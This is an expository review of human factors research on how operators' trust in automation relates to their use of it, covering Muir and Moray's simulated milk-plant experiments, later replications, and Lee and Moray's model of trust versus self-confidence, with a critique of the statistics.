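# How Trust Affects Operators' Use of Automation in Supervisory and Shared Control

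## What supervisory control, shared control, trust and use mean

Trust in automation is a subject in human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Its best-known claim is that operators use automation they trust and do by hand the tasks they do not trust it with. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, stated this in nearly the same words after two experiments with a simulated milk plant, and suggested that trust ratings could help predict how people and machines will divide the work. Researchers have since tested the claim with pilots, drivers, railway signallers and robot operators.

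Researchers have not always meant the same thing by "trust" or "use". The claim that operators use automation more when they trust it sounds close to a truism, but whether it is one depends on how the two terms are defined.

### Automation and who has control

Automation is technology that carries out a task, or part of one, that a person could do. A dishwasher is automation in this sense. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, worded it a little differently, as a machine's execution of a function that a human previously carried out. For the claim about trust, "could do" is the part that matters. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, mention military aircraft so unstable that they cannot fly at all if the computer fails. No pilot can choose to do that computer's job by hand, so there is no choice for trust to influence.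 (The operator, throughout this literature, is the person responsible for the task, and that includes drivers, pilots and signallers.)

In supervisory control, the automation does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and can step in. The name comes from an analogy with a boss who gives general instructions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and send back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give a very simple example, a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it and make small adjustments, intervene where necessary, and learn something for the next plan. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals. The supervisor returns from intervening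 to instructing less often, and uses what was learned to plan again only over long periods. The claim that trust affects use mostly concerns instructing and intervening, when an operator hands a task over or takes it back.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined sharing control as a person and a computer working on the same task at the same time, and trading control as their working on the same task at different times. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a lane-keeping system as an example of sharing, because it applies a turning force to the steering wheel while the driver is also steering. Cruise control is an example of trading, because either the driver or the system sets the speed at any moment. A driver using both systems shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

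Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. Inagaki includes power steering, and also a driver who steers while the computer controls the speed, because the two perform complementary parts of one function. De Winter and colleagues require that the person and the automation each be able, under the right conditions, to do the task alone, a test that power steering presumably fails. They also complain that even human factors experts use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters, when much of what those experts describe is trading control.

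What counts as "using" the automation depends on how the operator and the automation share the work. Where control passes back and forth, the automation is either on or off, and a researcher can time how long it is on. Where both act on the same steering wheel, the automation may be on throughout, so the quantity of interest is control authority, meaning how much of the final action comes from the person and how much from the machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, the review that supplied most of the field's vocabulary, treat use as engaging or disengaging the automation, but acknowledge that this is a simplification and that use is often a matter of degree.

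### Trust as an attitude, use as a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable if things go wrong. If the outcome is certain or the person has nothing to lose, trust isn't involved, so experimenters have to put something at stake. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of how researchers measure trust, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) cite one study that offered bonuses for running a simulated pasteurisation plant well and another that used the risk of a simulated attack on a convoy.

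The most widely used definition in research on organisations came from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), for whom trust was a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. Some authors went further and defined trust as the act of putting oneself at risk.

The choice among these definitions matters because if trusting a machine just means letting it do the job, then "operators use the automation they trust" is true by definition and no experiment could disprove it. Lee and See separate the attitude from the behaviour for a related reason. What operators do also depends on how busy they are, how well they understand the situation and how confident they are in their own skill, and a definition of trust that includes behaviour makes it hard to tell the effects of trust from the effects of these other factors.

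Use is the behaviour of switching automation on and leaving it on. Parasuraman and Riley specify that it is voluntary. A pilot who is ordered to leave the autopilot on reveals little about trust by doing so.

Lee and See connect trust to use with a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a driver has noticed that her cruise control held a steady speed on her last ten trips (belief). She feels comfortable leaving the speed to it (attitude, which here is trust). She decides to switch it on when she reaches the motorway (intention), and then does so (behaviour).

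Lee and See describe two cases in which an operator trusts the automation but doesn't use it. In one, the operator intends to use it but has no time to engage it. In the other, engaging it takes more effort than it saves, as when our driver has only two kilometres of motorway ahead of her. An observer would record no use in either case and could easily mistake this for distrust.

People can also use a system without trusting it much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may think poorly of a system and still have to depend on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds more ordinary motives, such as saving time or finding out what a system can do. These cases are consistent with Lee and See's claim, which is only that trust guides use without completely determining it. Parasuraman and Riley likewise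 warned that interactions between trust, workload and risk, together with large differences between individuals, make use hard to predict.

Some of a person's trust comes from disposition. The psychologist Julian Rotter treated trust as a lasting personality trait and measured it with a questionnaire. When people answered it twice, seven months apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.56. Most automation researchers instead study trust as an attitude towards a particular system, which changes with experience of that system. Disposition has the most influence at the start, when the operator has little else to judge the system by.

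### Dependence, monitoring and calibration

Dependence is a class of behaviour that includes use. It also includes following a machine's advice and responding to its alarms, where the person still carries out the action.

Monitoring means checking the automation by looking at it or at the data it works from. It is defined separately from use because deciding to use a system and deciding to check it are different decisions. Drzakowski based a thesis on this distinction, in which 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could call on an automatic screener. Sheridan and Hennessy had earlier suggested that an operator who does not trust a system may spend a lot of extra time checking it, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task by hand. If that is right, a moderate loss of trust could increase checking without changing use, and a study that logged only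 use would miss the effect.

Calibration is how well an operator's trust matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An operator whose trust has poor resolution might give nearly the same trust rating to a controller that fails once a month and to one that fails every hour. Trust also varies in specificity. An operator may trust a single function or the whole machine, and that trust may follow the machine's performance from moment to moment or only over the long run.

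Parasuraman and Riley gave the resulting mistakes their standard names. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting it when it would help. In a well-known case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

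False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm always sounds when the fault is present but also sounds in 5 of every 100 checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks, the alarm will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those will be false. An operator who understandably learns to ignore this alarm will also ignore it when the fault is real.

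Overtrust and distrust are attitudes, while misuse and disuse are behaviours. A driver who overtrusts a lane-keeping system but never switches it on does not misuse it.

### Ratings, logs and the word "reliance"

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking operators about it. Muir and Moray had operators rate their trust on a 100-point scale and then state how confident they were in that rating. John Lee and Neville Moray asked, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?", and also asked how confident operators were in running the pump by hand. The most popular published questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has twelve items, including "The system is reliable".

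A twelve-item checklist takes long enough that experimenters usually wait until a block of trials is over, so they miss any changes in trust within the block. A single question can be asked much more often, though it still interrupts the work. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common method was a scale researchers had made up for their own study, often with only one item, which makes results hard to compare across studies. They also report evidence that the twelve-item checklist is biased towards positive answers.

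Use is easier to measure than trust. The simulator or vehicle records every switch between manual and automatic control, and the researcher divides the time in automatic by the total time. An operator who leaves a controller on for 15 minutes of a 20-minute run has a use score of 75 percent. In tasks divided into separate trials, the score is the share of trials in which the operator chose the automation.

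Many studies, however, have treated such scores as a measure of trust itself. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists the amount of use as one of the two main ways researchers have measured trust, along with ratings. This is risky because, as Kohn and colleagues point out, an overloaded operator may leave the automation on because they have no attention to spare, and people tend to rely on themselves when the risk is high. A study that measures trust by use also cannot test whether trust and use go together.

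"Reliance" has different meanings in different papers. Lee and See use it to mean engaging the automation, which is the same as use. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* defines it more narrowly, as the share of trials in which the participant passed the bag, out of all those in which the aid had found no target. It uses "compliance" for agreement with the aid on trials where the aid did indicate a target. A screener who passed every bag, whatever the aid indicated, would score 100 percent on reliance and zero on compliance.

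*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their output, discusses another form of reliance, which is how far people move their own estimate towards the machine's advice. Someone who prices a house at 200,000, sees advice of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has moved halfway. In work on AI advice, "appropriate reliance" means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it and found the constructs still fragmented. Two papers that disagree about whether trust predicts reliance may therefore have measured different behaviours.

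### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even with good measures, "more trust goes with more use" can mean two things, and one can hold without the other.

A between-person correlation measures whether operators who trust the automation more than others also use it more. Researchers take a trust score and a use score from each operator and correlate the two across the group.

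A within-person relation concerns whether an operator uses the automation more at times when they trust it more. To find it, a researcher has to measure both trust and use repeatedly in the same person.

### Where the idea came from

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate people's relations with machines as it does their relations with one another. He returned to the subject at a workshop that nine experts, including Moray, held in Florida in February 1983. The workshop report, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, has a short passage on trust that already contains most of the later claim. They wrote that it is "the perception of trustworthiness that determines operator behavior", regardless of how trustworthy the system actually is. They wanted a theory of trust in supervisory control, and said that someone would have to study what the right criteria for trust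 were.

The participants expected novices to distrust a new system, but they knew of a 1982 study by Wood in which relatively inexperienced operators chose to give a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

Bonnie Muir set out a theory of trust in machines in two papers, published in 1987 and 1994. Muir started from research on trust between people, in particular Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's work on close relationships. In their account, trust rests first on predictability (can I tell what my partner will do?), then on dependability (can I consistently count on my partner?), and finally on faith, a general judgement that goes beyond the evidence so far. Muir argued that trust in a machine develops through similar stages.

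Lee and See have reservations about the parallel between trust in people and trust in machines. A machine has no intentions, so only the people who designed it can have loyalty or goodwill. Trust between people is also mutual, and each person knows that the other is forming an opinion, which does not happen between an operator and a pump. These differences make it uncertain how much of the theory applies to machines, a question Muir and Moray tested in the simulated milk plant.

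## Trust and manual intervention in a simulated milk plant

To test Muir's theory, Muir and Moray needed a job that an operator could hand to a machine and take back at any moment. They chose a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises raw milk. A detailed account of it comes from Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba in Japan that repeated the work with a newly programmed copy of the plant. (This is Jieun Lee, a different person from the John Lee of Lee and See.)

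### How the plant works

Raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump sends it through a heater, where steam warms it, and then to a three-way valve, which sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat to be reheated.

The operator controls the heater and the pump. The heater has no automatic mode, so the operator always sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand. In manual mode, the operator types in a target flow rate for the pump. In automatic mode, a controller matches the rate to the milk coming into the plant, which keeps the level in the vat roughly steady. An operator who pumps much faster than milk arrives will drain the vat. Lee told participants to keep the level near 500 litres, and an empty vat crashed the plant and ended the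 run.

The score is the amount of pasteurised milk divided by the amount that left the main vat. If 1,000 litres leave the vat and 930 reach the output, while 40 come back too cool and 30 burn, the score is 93 percent.

The experimenters then made the pump unreliable in two ways. It could deliver a different flow from the one requested, and its display could show a different flow from the one delivered. The control and the display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a random amount, which makes nine versions of the pump. In Lee's copy the constant errors were 10 percent, so an operator who asks for 20 litres a second from a pump with both constant errors gets 22 and reads 24.2 on the screen. The random control error was much smaller, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, so a request for 20 usually produced between 19.2 and 20.8.

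An operator who understands a constant control error can easily work around it, for example by setting a target of about 18.2 litres to get 20. Switching to manual lets the operator choose such targets, but it doesn't repair the pump, because the fault is in how the pump responds to its target.

### What Muir and Moray found

Muir recruited graduate students for both experiments. According to Lee, those in the first had experience with process control or thermodynamics, and those in the second were studying engineering. Lee's comparison of the original study with the replications lists six participants, all men, who could earn a bonus. They trained for seven sessions and had to score at least 80 percent before the main experiment, in which they averaged 97.3.

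Operators rated the pump by marking 100-millimetre lines. One question asked how far they trusted the pump overall, and others asked about the qualities that make up trust in Muir's theory. Muir had taken predictability, dependability and faith from Rempel and colleagues, and three expectations from Barber's 1983 work on trust in society: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people will be competent at their jobs, and that they will meet their responsibilities, if necessary by putting other people's interests first. Muir and Moray tested whether competence or responsibility better explained trust in the pump. They defined competence as producing the requested flow, and responsibility as doing the task the pump was designed for and maintaining the volume of milk in the system.

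The abstract of *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Lee adds that responsibility predicted trust better than competence did for only one of the nine pumps, the one with a constant control error and a random display error.

Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when the fault had no effect on the performance of the whole plant. If a pump's display reads 10 percent high, the milk need not spoil as long as the operator is watching the temperature and the vat. But it may still be reasonable to trust that pump less, because a component that gives wrong readings may well develop a worse fault later, and the operator has few other clues to its condition.

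Random errors reduced trust more than constant ones, for both control and display. Over the four runs that operators did with each pump, trust rose when the pump's control was accurate or wrong by a constant amount, but not when the control error was random. Lee interprets this as operators regaining trust in the pump once they understood how a constant error behaved, which they could not do with a random error.

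Muir and Moray also examined how far distrust would spread. A fault in one function of the pump lowered operators' trust in the other, so a bad display, for instance, could reduce their trust in the pump's control. Distrust did not spread to a separate automatic component of the same plant, or to other systems. The separate component was presumably the three-way valve, for which Lee says the original study found no significant effect. In Lee and See's terms, operators' trust was specific to components and less specific to functions.

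Besides the famous result on use, Muir and Moray found that operators watched trusted automation less.

### How strong the original correlation was

The abstract reports "a high positive correlation" between trust and use, without a number. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected such correlations from many studies and lists two values from the paper, .71 and −.16. The abstract's phrase fits .71 but not −.16, which is a slight tendency for operators with more trust to use the automation less.

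Patton lists six people beside each value and treats both as correlations between people, but does not say which data they were computed from. A researcher could average each operator's trust and use over the whole experiment and correlate the six pairs of averages, which would show whether the more trusting operators used the automation more. Or the researcher could correlate 54 pairs, using each operator's ratings for each of the nine pumps, which would mix differences between operators with changes in the same operator from pump to pump.

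If .71 comes from six independent pairs, it is very imprecise. The usual way to find a 95% interval for a correlation begins by converting it to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.887

On that scale, the standard error for n pairs is 1/√(n − 3). With six pairs it is 1/√3, or about 0.577. The interval is then

0.887 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or −0.244 to 2.019

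and converting both ends back to correlations gives about −.24 to .97. Six people with a correlation of .71 are therefore compatible with an almost perfect relation between trust and use, with none at all, and with a weak negative one. The same calculation for −.16 gives −.86 to .75. The two values look contradictory, but with so few people they could easily come from the same underlying relation.

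With 54 pairs, the interval around .71 would shrink to about .55 to .82. That range would be too narrow, because one operator's nine ratings are not independent. An operator who likes automation will tend to give high ratings and leave the controller on across pumps, so that one person's habit would be counted nine times.

Patton also lists a correlation of −.41 between trust and monitoring, again with six people. The negative sign agrees with the abstract, but if the six pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −.92 to .60.

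The correlation is also harder to interpret because the original six operators had the pump in automatic mode only 11.67 percent of the time, according to Lee. One operator could have produced that average by using automatic mode 70 percent of the time while the other five never used it. The real distribution may have been more even, but with so little use in total, one or two heavy users could determine the size of a correlation between people.

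### The replications

Lee ran the experiment again with twelve male students from the University of Tsukuba. They trained for 8 to 17 sessions of about three hours each, until they could keep their score above 80 percent. Each student then did four runs with each of the nine pumps. Lee discarded the data from three students who let the main vat run empty, leaving nine students.

The original participants had been engineers, so Lee also ran a shorter version with twelve engineering undergraduates, six of them women. They did one run with each pump after an average of 4.5 training sessions. Two crashed the plant, which left ten participants.

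Lee and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2021. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported two experiments with the plant, the second also with engineering students. Lee's analysis of the engineering students draws partly on the work of Long and colleagues, so the two accounts probably overlap and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

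An online atlas of replications lists only the 2021 paper under *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, with the outcome "failed". That outcome refers to the order in which the components of trust take over from one another, not to the link between trust and use.

Muir had expected predictability to matter first, then dependability and finally faith, as in close relationships, but Muir and Moray found the reverse. Faith best predicted overall trust at the beginning, then dependability, and finally predictability. Other researchers have widely cited this finding, which suggested that people begin with a leap of faith and look at the evidence later.

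In Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. After the operators first experienced automatic mode, it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45 percent for faith and 42 percent for predictability. Among the engineering students, dependability was the best predictor at three of the four stages, and faith was the best at the end of training. Long and colleagues also found that dependability was the best predictor at the start, and that predictability and faith became important later. Lee suggests that people have changed since the 1980s because they now grow up surrounded by automation.

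A simpler explanation is that the wording of the questions made dependability likely to predict overall trust better than faith did. The dependability question asked how far operators could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether they trusted it. The faith question asked whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, and an operator can trust a pump without having any view on that.

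The method was also unlikely to establish an order. At each stage Lee, following Muir and Moray, used stepwise regression, which picks the predictor that accounts for the most variation and adds others only if they improve the result. When the predictors are closely related, small chance differences in the data decide which one it picks. Lee noticed the problem and ran separate analyses. After the first training session, predictability and faith together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in trust, and dependability alone accounted for 80 percent. With nine people, that difference is too small to favor either account. The original order came from even fewer people, so the replications are better evidence that the order is unknown than that dependability comes first.

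The finding about competence did not fully replicate either. In the first replication, responsibility predicted overall trust better than competence did for eight of the nine pumps. But operators' ratings of competence and responsibility correlated at .79, and Muir and Moray had concluded that both contribute to trust. In both the original study and the replications, operators trusted a pump more when they thought it was doing its job well, though the studies differ on which rating best predicted trust.

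The findings about faults held up better. In both of Lee's experiments, random display errors lowered overall trust. In the first, trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a random display error, though display errors had no significant effect on the score. Control errors had no significant effect on overall trust, even though a constant control error lost milk and lowered the score to 90.8, from 95.1 with random control errors. Operators therefore lost trust over errors that did no significant harm to their performance, much as Muir and Moray had said about harmless signs of incompetence. One likely reason is that operators could see the display jump but couldn't easily tell why their score had dropped. Nine of the twelve students in the first experiment noticed errors, but they couldn't say how the control errors differed from the display errors.

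The engineering students' distrust also spread from the pump's display to its control. A random display error reduced their trust in the control from 81 to 69, although the control had not changed. Lee found no such effect in the first replication.

### Trust and time in automatic mode

Lee's participants used the automatic pump far more than Muir and Moray's had.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee, first replication | Lee, engineering students |
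|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean score (%) | 97.3 | 93.6 | 87.5 |
| Manual pump adjustments | 30.1 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Time in automatic mode (%) | 11.7 | 63.9 | 26.9 |
| Correlation of trust with use | .71 and −.16 | .31 | .09 |

(The figure of 63.9 percent is the average over the nine pumps. Another table in the thesis prints an overall figure of 71.4 percent without explaining the difference.)

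Lee attributes the increase partly to familiarity with automation and partly to low self-confidence. Eight of the twelve students in the first replication chose automatic mode from the start of training to the end of the experiment, and participants said in interviews that they found the task hard and expected the controller to get better scores. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. The original operators worked for a bonus, unlike Lee's. The pump in Lee's copy started at 20 litres a second, whereas a picture of the original screen shows 80, and Lee thinks the larger values may have made the plant easier to understand. The experiments also took place some three decades apart, in Canada and Japan.

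Lee's statistics overstate how certain the increase is. The comparison between the first replication and the original gives an effect size, Cohen's d, of 23.67. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The value is this high because the test compared nine pump averages with nine others, as its 16 degrees of freedom show. The averages for the nine pumps are all between 60 and 68 percent, so the spread is tiny. The operators differed far more, with three of the nine using only automatic mode and three others using only manual mode.

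The same was true of the engineering students. With the fault-free pump, they spent a mean of 30.00 percent of their time in automatic mode, with a standard deviation of 48.30. Ten people can produce those figures only if three left the controller on for the whole run and the other seven never used it. When use is this close to all-or-nothing, three or four people changing their habits is enough to account for the whole difference between Lee's two groups.

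This affects the correlations between trust and use, which test the famous claim more directly than anything else in the replications. In the first replication, Lee found a statistically significant correlation of .31 between overall trust in the pump and time in automatic mode, which means that trust accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in use. Higher trust was also associated with fewer manual adjustments (r = −.48). Among the engineering students, the corresponding correlations were .09 and −.08, and neither was significant.

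The .31 correlation comes from 324 pairs, one for each run by each of nine people. If all 324 were independent, the 95% interval would be about .21 to .41. But an operator who kept the pump in automatic mode throughout contributed 36 pairs with the same value for use. If the 324 pairs are only as informative as nine independent pairs, the interval widens to between −.45 and .81. The correct interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second. The .09 comes from 90 pairs from ten people and has the same problem.

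Lee's table of averages also shows how the same operators' use of automation changed when faults lowered their trust. In the first replication, going from an accurate display to a random display error lowered average trust by 8 points, and average time in automatic mode fell from 65 to 63 percent. Among the engineering students, trust fell by 9 points and automatic time fell from 30 to 26 percent, and Lee's analysis did not support an effect of the display on use. Operators trusted the pump less but used automatic mode almost as much, which counts against a strong within-person relation between trust and use, at least for drops in trust of this size. Average trust never went below 70 with any pump in either experiment, so the results can't show what operators do with automation they seriously distrust.

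The trust question also had a problem, because it asked operators to rate the pump, which they used in both manual and automatic modes. Someone who thought the pump excellent and enjoyed setting it by hand would give a high trust rating and spend no time in automatic mode. This seems to have happened often. When the engineering students were also asked to say yes or no to whether they trusted the pump, and to state which mode they preferred, they said they trusted it in 75 of 90 cases but preferred the automatic controller in only 27. A question about the controller, like the one John Lee and Neville Moray used for their steam pump, would have been a fairer test.

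Convenience mattered too. After first trying automatic mode, 10 of 11 engineering students said they wanted to use it, for a better score and for convenience. Six then ran the experiment by hand. Of the five who kept using the automatic controller, four said convenience mattered more than performance.

Some of Lee's participants did the opposite of what the theory predicts. They had used automatic mode in training but switched to manual when the experiment began, before they were good at manual control. After failing several times in a row, they gave the pump very low trust ratings and went back to automatic mode.

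## Trust weighed against confidence in one's own skill

Operators can sensibly go back to a machine they distrust if they have even less confidence in their own manual control. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators weigh their trust in the automatic controller against their self-confidence, meaning how they rate their own ability to do the task by hand, and that they use the controller when their trust is greater.

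### Following trust from trial to trial

Lee and Moray's first experiment, reported in 1992, used a pasteurisation plant like Muir's but let operators hand over more of the control to automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could run by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trial 26 a pump failed to respond accurately to its setting, and another pump fault occurred on trial 40.

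According to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that both Lee and Moray reviewed, the faults averaged 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent of the operator's setting. The ratings came every six minutes, so 60 trials would take about six hours.

Trust rose a little while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a "trust transfer function". Engineers use the term transfer function for a formula that relates what goes into a system to what comes out of it over time. Here the inputs are the plant's performance and the pump's faults, and the output is the operator's trust. With its terms grouped, the version in Raeth and Reising's report is:

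Trust(t) = 0.570 × Trust(t − 1) + 0.062 × [P(t) − 0.210 × P(t − 1)] − 0.740 × [F(t) − 0.400 × F(t − 1)]

The current trial is t, and t − 1 is the previous one. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and F is the size of the fault, from 0 for no fault to 4 for the largest. A little over half of an operator's trust carries over from each trial to the next. Good performance raises trust, and faults lower it. Performance and faults on the previous trial also affect trust, with smaller weights and opposite signs.

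If the plant runs steadily at 80 percent with no faults, trust settles at 9.1, the level at which the 43 percent lost on each trial equals the 3.9 points that performance adds. One fault of the largest size, with no loss of performance, lowers trust to 6.2. Once the pump is working again, trust is 8.6, 8.8 and 8.9 on the next three trials. If the same fault lasts for ten trials, trust falls to about 5.0, then recovers to 7.9, 8.4 and 8.7 on the three trials after the fault ends.

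With these coefficients, most of the recovery in trust comes on the first good trial, and only the remainder is slow. A fault that also spoils milk has a longer effect because performance falls too. Researchers usually emphasise that trust takes time to recover. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, cite the 1992 experiment as evidence that trust is neither lost nor recovered instantly. The formula is a statistical fit and shouldn't be taken too literally. At a steady performance of 90 percent, it puts trust just above 10, the maximum on the scale. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding terms from two or three trials back did not improve the fit.

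Yang and colleagues had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Participants rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials, and its errors changed their trust more than its successes did. Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. A participant who chose wrongly has reason to doubt their memory, so the same trial could raise trust and lower self-confidence. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a Purdue University thesis, also treats trust and self-confidence as coupled, in a model based on data from 340 participants. But Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that the reliability of automation affected trust but not self-confidence, so the coupling may depend on the task.

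### From trust to the choice of control

John Lee's (1992) thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with the simulated plant. In the second, operators divided the work between themselves and the controllers in a way that corresponded to their combined trust and self-confidence.

Suppose two operators, Ines and Paul, both rate their trust in a pump's controller at 7 out of 10, but Ines rates her own control of the pump at 4 and Paul rates his at 9. Ines would leave the pump in automatic and Paul would run it by hand, because each weighs trust in the controller against confidence in their own skill.

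Now a fault lowers both trust ratings to 5. Ines still trusts the controller more than herself, and Paul still doesn't, so neither changes mode. A researcher who recorded only trust and use would see trust drop two points with no change in use. If a worse fault lowers trust to 3, Ines will switch to manual, but Paul still won't change mode. Ines would also switch to manual if the pump never failed and her trust stayed at 7, but she practised until she rated herself at 8.

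The example shows how trust and use could be only weakly related in the milk plant even if trust mattered to every operator. Several of Jieun Lee's students used only one mode, as Paul does. Weighing trust against self-confidence could also explain the behavior of the six operators in the original study, whose long training and high scores may have made them confident enough to run the pump mostly by hand. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

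Lee and Moray's formal model, which they published in 1994, is less abrupt than the simple rule. In Raeth and Reising's account it is:

Use(t) = φ × Use(t − 1) + A₁ × [Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)] + A₂ × Bias + A₃ × noise

Use is the percentage of the work that the operator leaves to the automation. The first term is a share, φ, of the operator's previous use. The second compares trust with self-confidence. Bias is each operator's constant, general leaning towards or away from automation, and noise is unpredictable variation. A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the weights on the last three terms.

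Because the equation includes past use, operators in this model can be slow to react. An operator with a large φ who loses trust in a pump will reduce automatic control gradually over several trials, and one with a strong bias may barely reduce it.

### What the 60.9 to 86.5 percent includes

According to the abstract of John Lee's thesis, the time series model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. These figures are much higher than the roughly 10 percent that Jieun Lee found for trust alone, but they cover the whole model, including the individual biases and, if the 1994 equation is the same model, past use.

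Past use alone can account for a very high share of the variance in the use of automation. If an operator runs a pump by hand for 30 trials and then leaves it in automatic for the next 30, a model that predicts each trial's mode by copying the previous trial's will be wrong once in 59 predictions. It will account for about 93 percent of the variance in use without any information about trust or self-confidence.

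The bias term can also account for much of the model's fit. If one operator always uses automatic control and another never does, two constants describe their behaviour perfectly. In Lee's third experiment, these constants corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which gave them some psychological meaning. The experiment also showed that the model could describe use under different fault conditions. But a general liking for automation differs from trust in a particular pump that has just failed. Finding the contribution of trust and self-confidence would require removing their term from the model and measuring how much worse the fit became.

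Raeth and Reising show how much the equation's predictions depend on its weights. They adapted it to predict how much work a fighter pilot would leave to a computer, but they chose the weights themselves and ran it only as a simulation, without pilots. For an experienced pilot, they gave trust minus self-confidence a weight of 0.80 and bias a weight of 0.10. For an inexperienced pilot, the weights were 0.33 and 0.57. During the second of two failures, the simulated experienced pilot left 14 percent of the work to the automation and the inexperienced one left 34 percent. With different weights, the same equation can therefore describe someone whose choices depend mostly on trust and self-confidence or someone guided mostly by habit or attitude.

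In the fourth experiment in Lee's thesis, on monitoring, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray had also found. Certain patterns in the order of their checks were associated with poor performance.

### Human partners

Operators can also hand a task to another person, and they may decide differently when they do. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared the two cases in simulated process control, where participants could give work to automation or, in an equivalent situation, to a human partner. Trust was related to the division of work in the same way with both kinds of partner, but the relation was weaker with the human.

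Their second experiment suggests a reason. The division of work depended strongly on how trustworthy operators thought they would seem to their partner when that partner was human, but not when it was automation. This supports Lee and See's reservation that trust between people is mutual in a way that trust in a machine is not. An operator may keep a task that a colleague could do better because handing it over might look like shirking, but wouldn't have that worry with a pump controller.

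### Confidence and actual skill

An operator who follows Lee and Moray's rule will make good choices only if their ratings of trust and self-confidence are both accurate. Suppose an operator gets 60 percent of decisions right by hand, an aid gets 80 percent right, and the operator rates self-confidence at 8 and trust at 7. The operator will work by hand, as the rule predicts, and make twice as many errors as the aid would.

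Victor Riley's experiments in the mid-1990s suggest that such mistakes are likely. According to Patton's summary, people's self-confidence influenced whether they used automation, but it poorly reflected their skill at the task, and their accuracy when doing the task by hand did not correlate with their use of automation. Riley varied many conditions at once, so it is hard to say what caused any particular result.

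Riley also studied risk, which doesn't appear in Lee and Moray's equation. Raeth and Reising quote his conclusion that people may rely less on automation when errors would have severe consequences and the automation has already proved unreliable. They also report that trust did not fall with the first failure and that danger affected it only after the second. Yet their model sets self-confidence at 100 minus the level of danger, so danger lowers pilots' confidence and moves them towards automation. They offset this by having danger limit how far trust can recover. Whether a frightened operator keeps control or hands it over presumably depends on whether the automation has failed before, and a single term for danger can't represent that.

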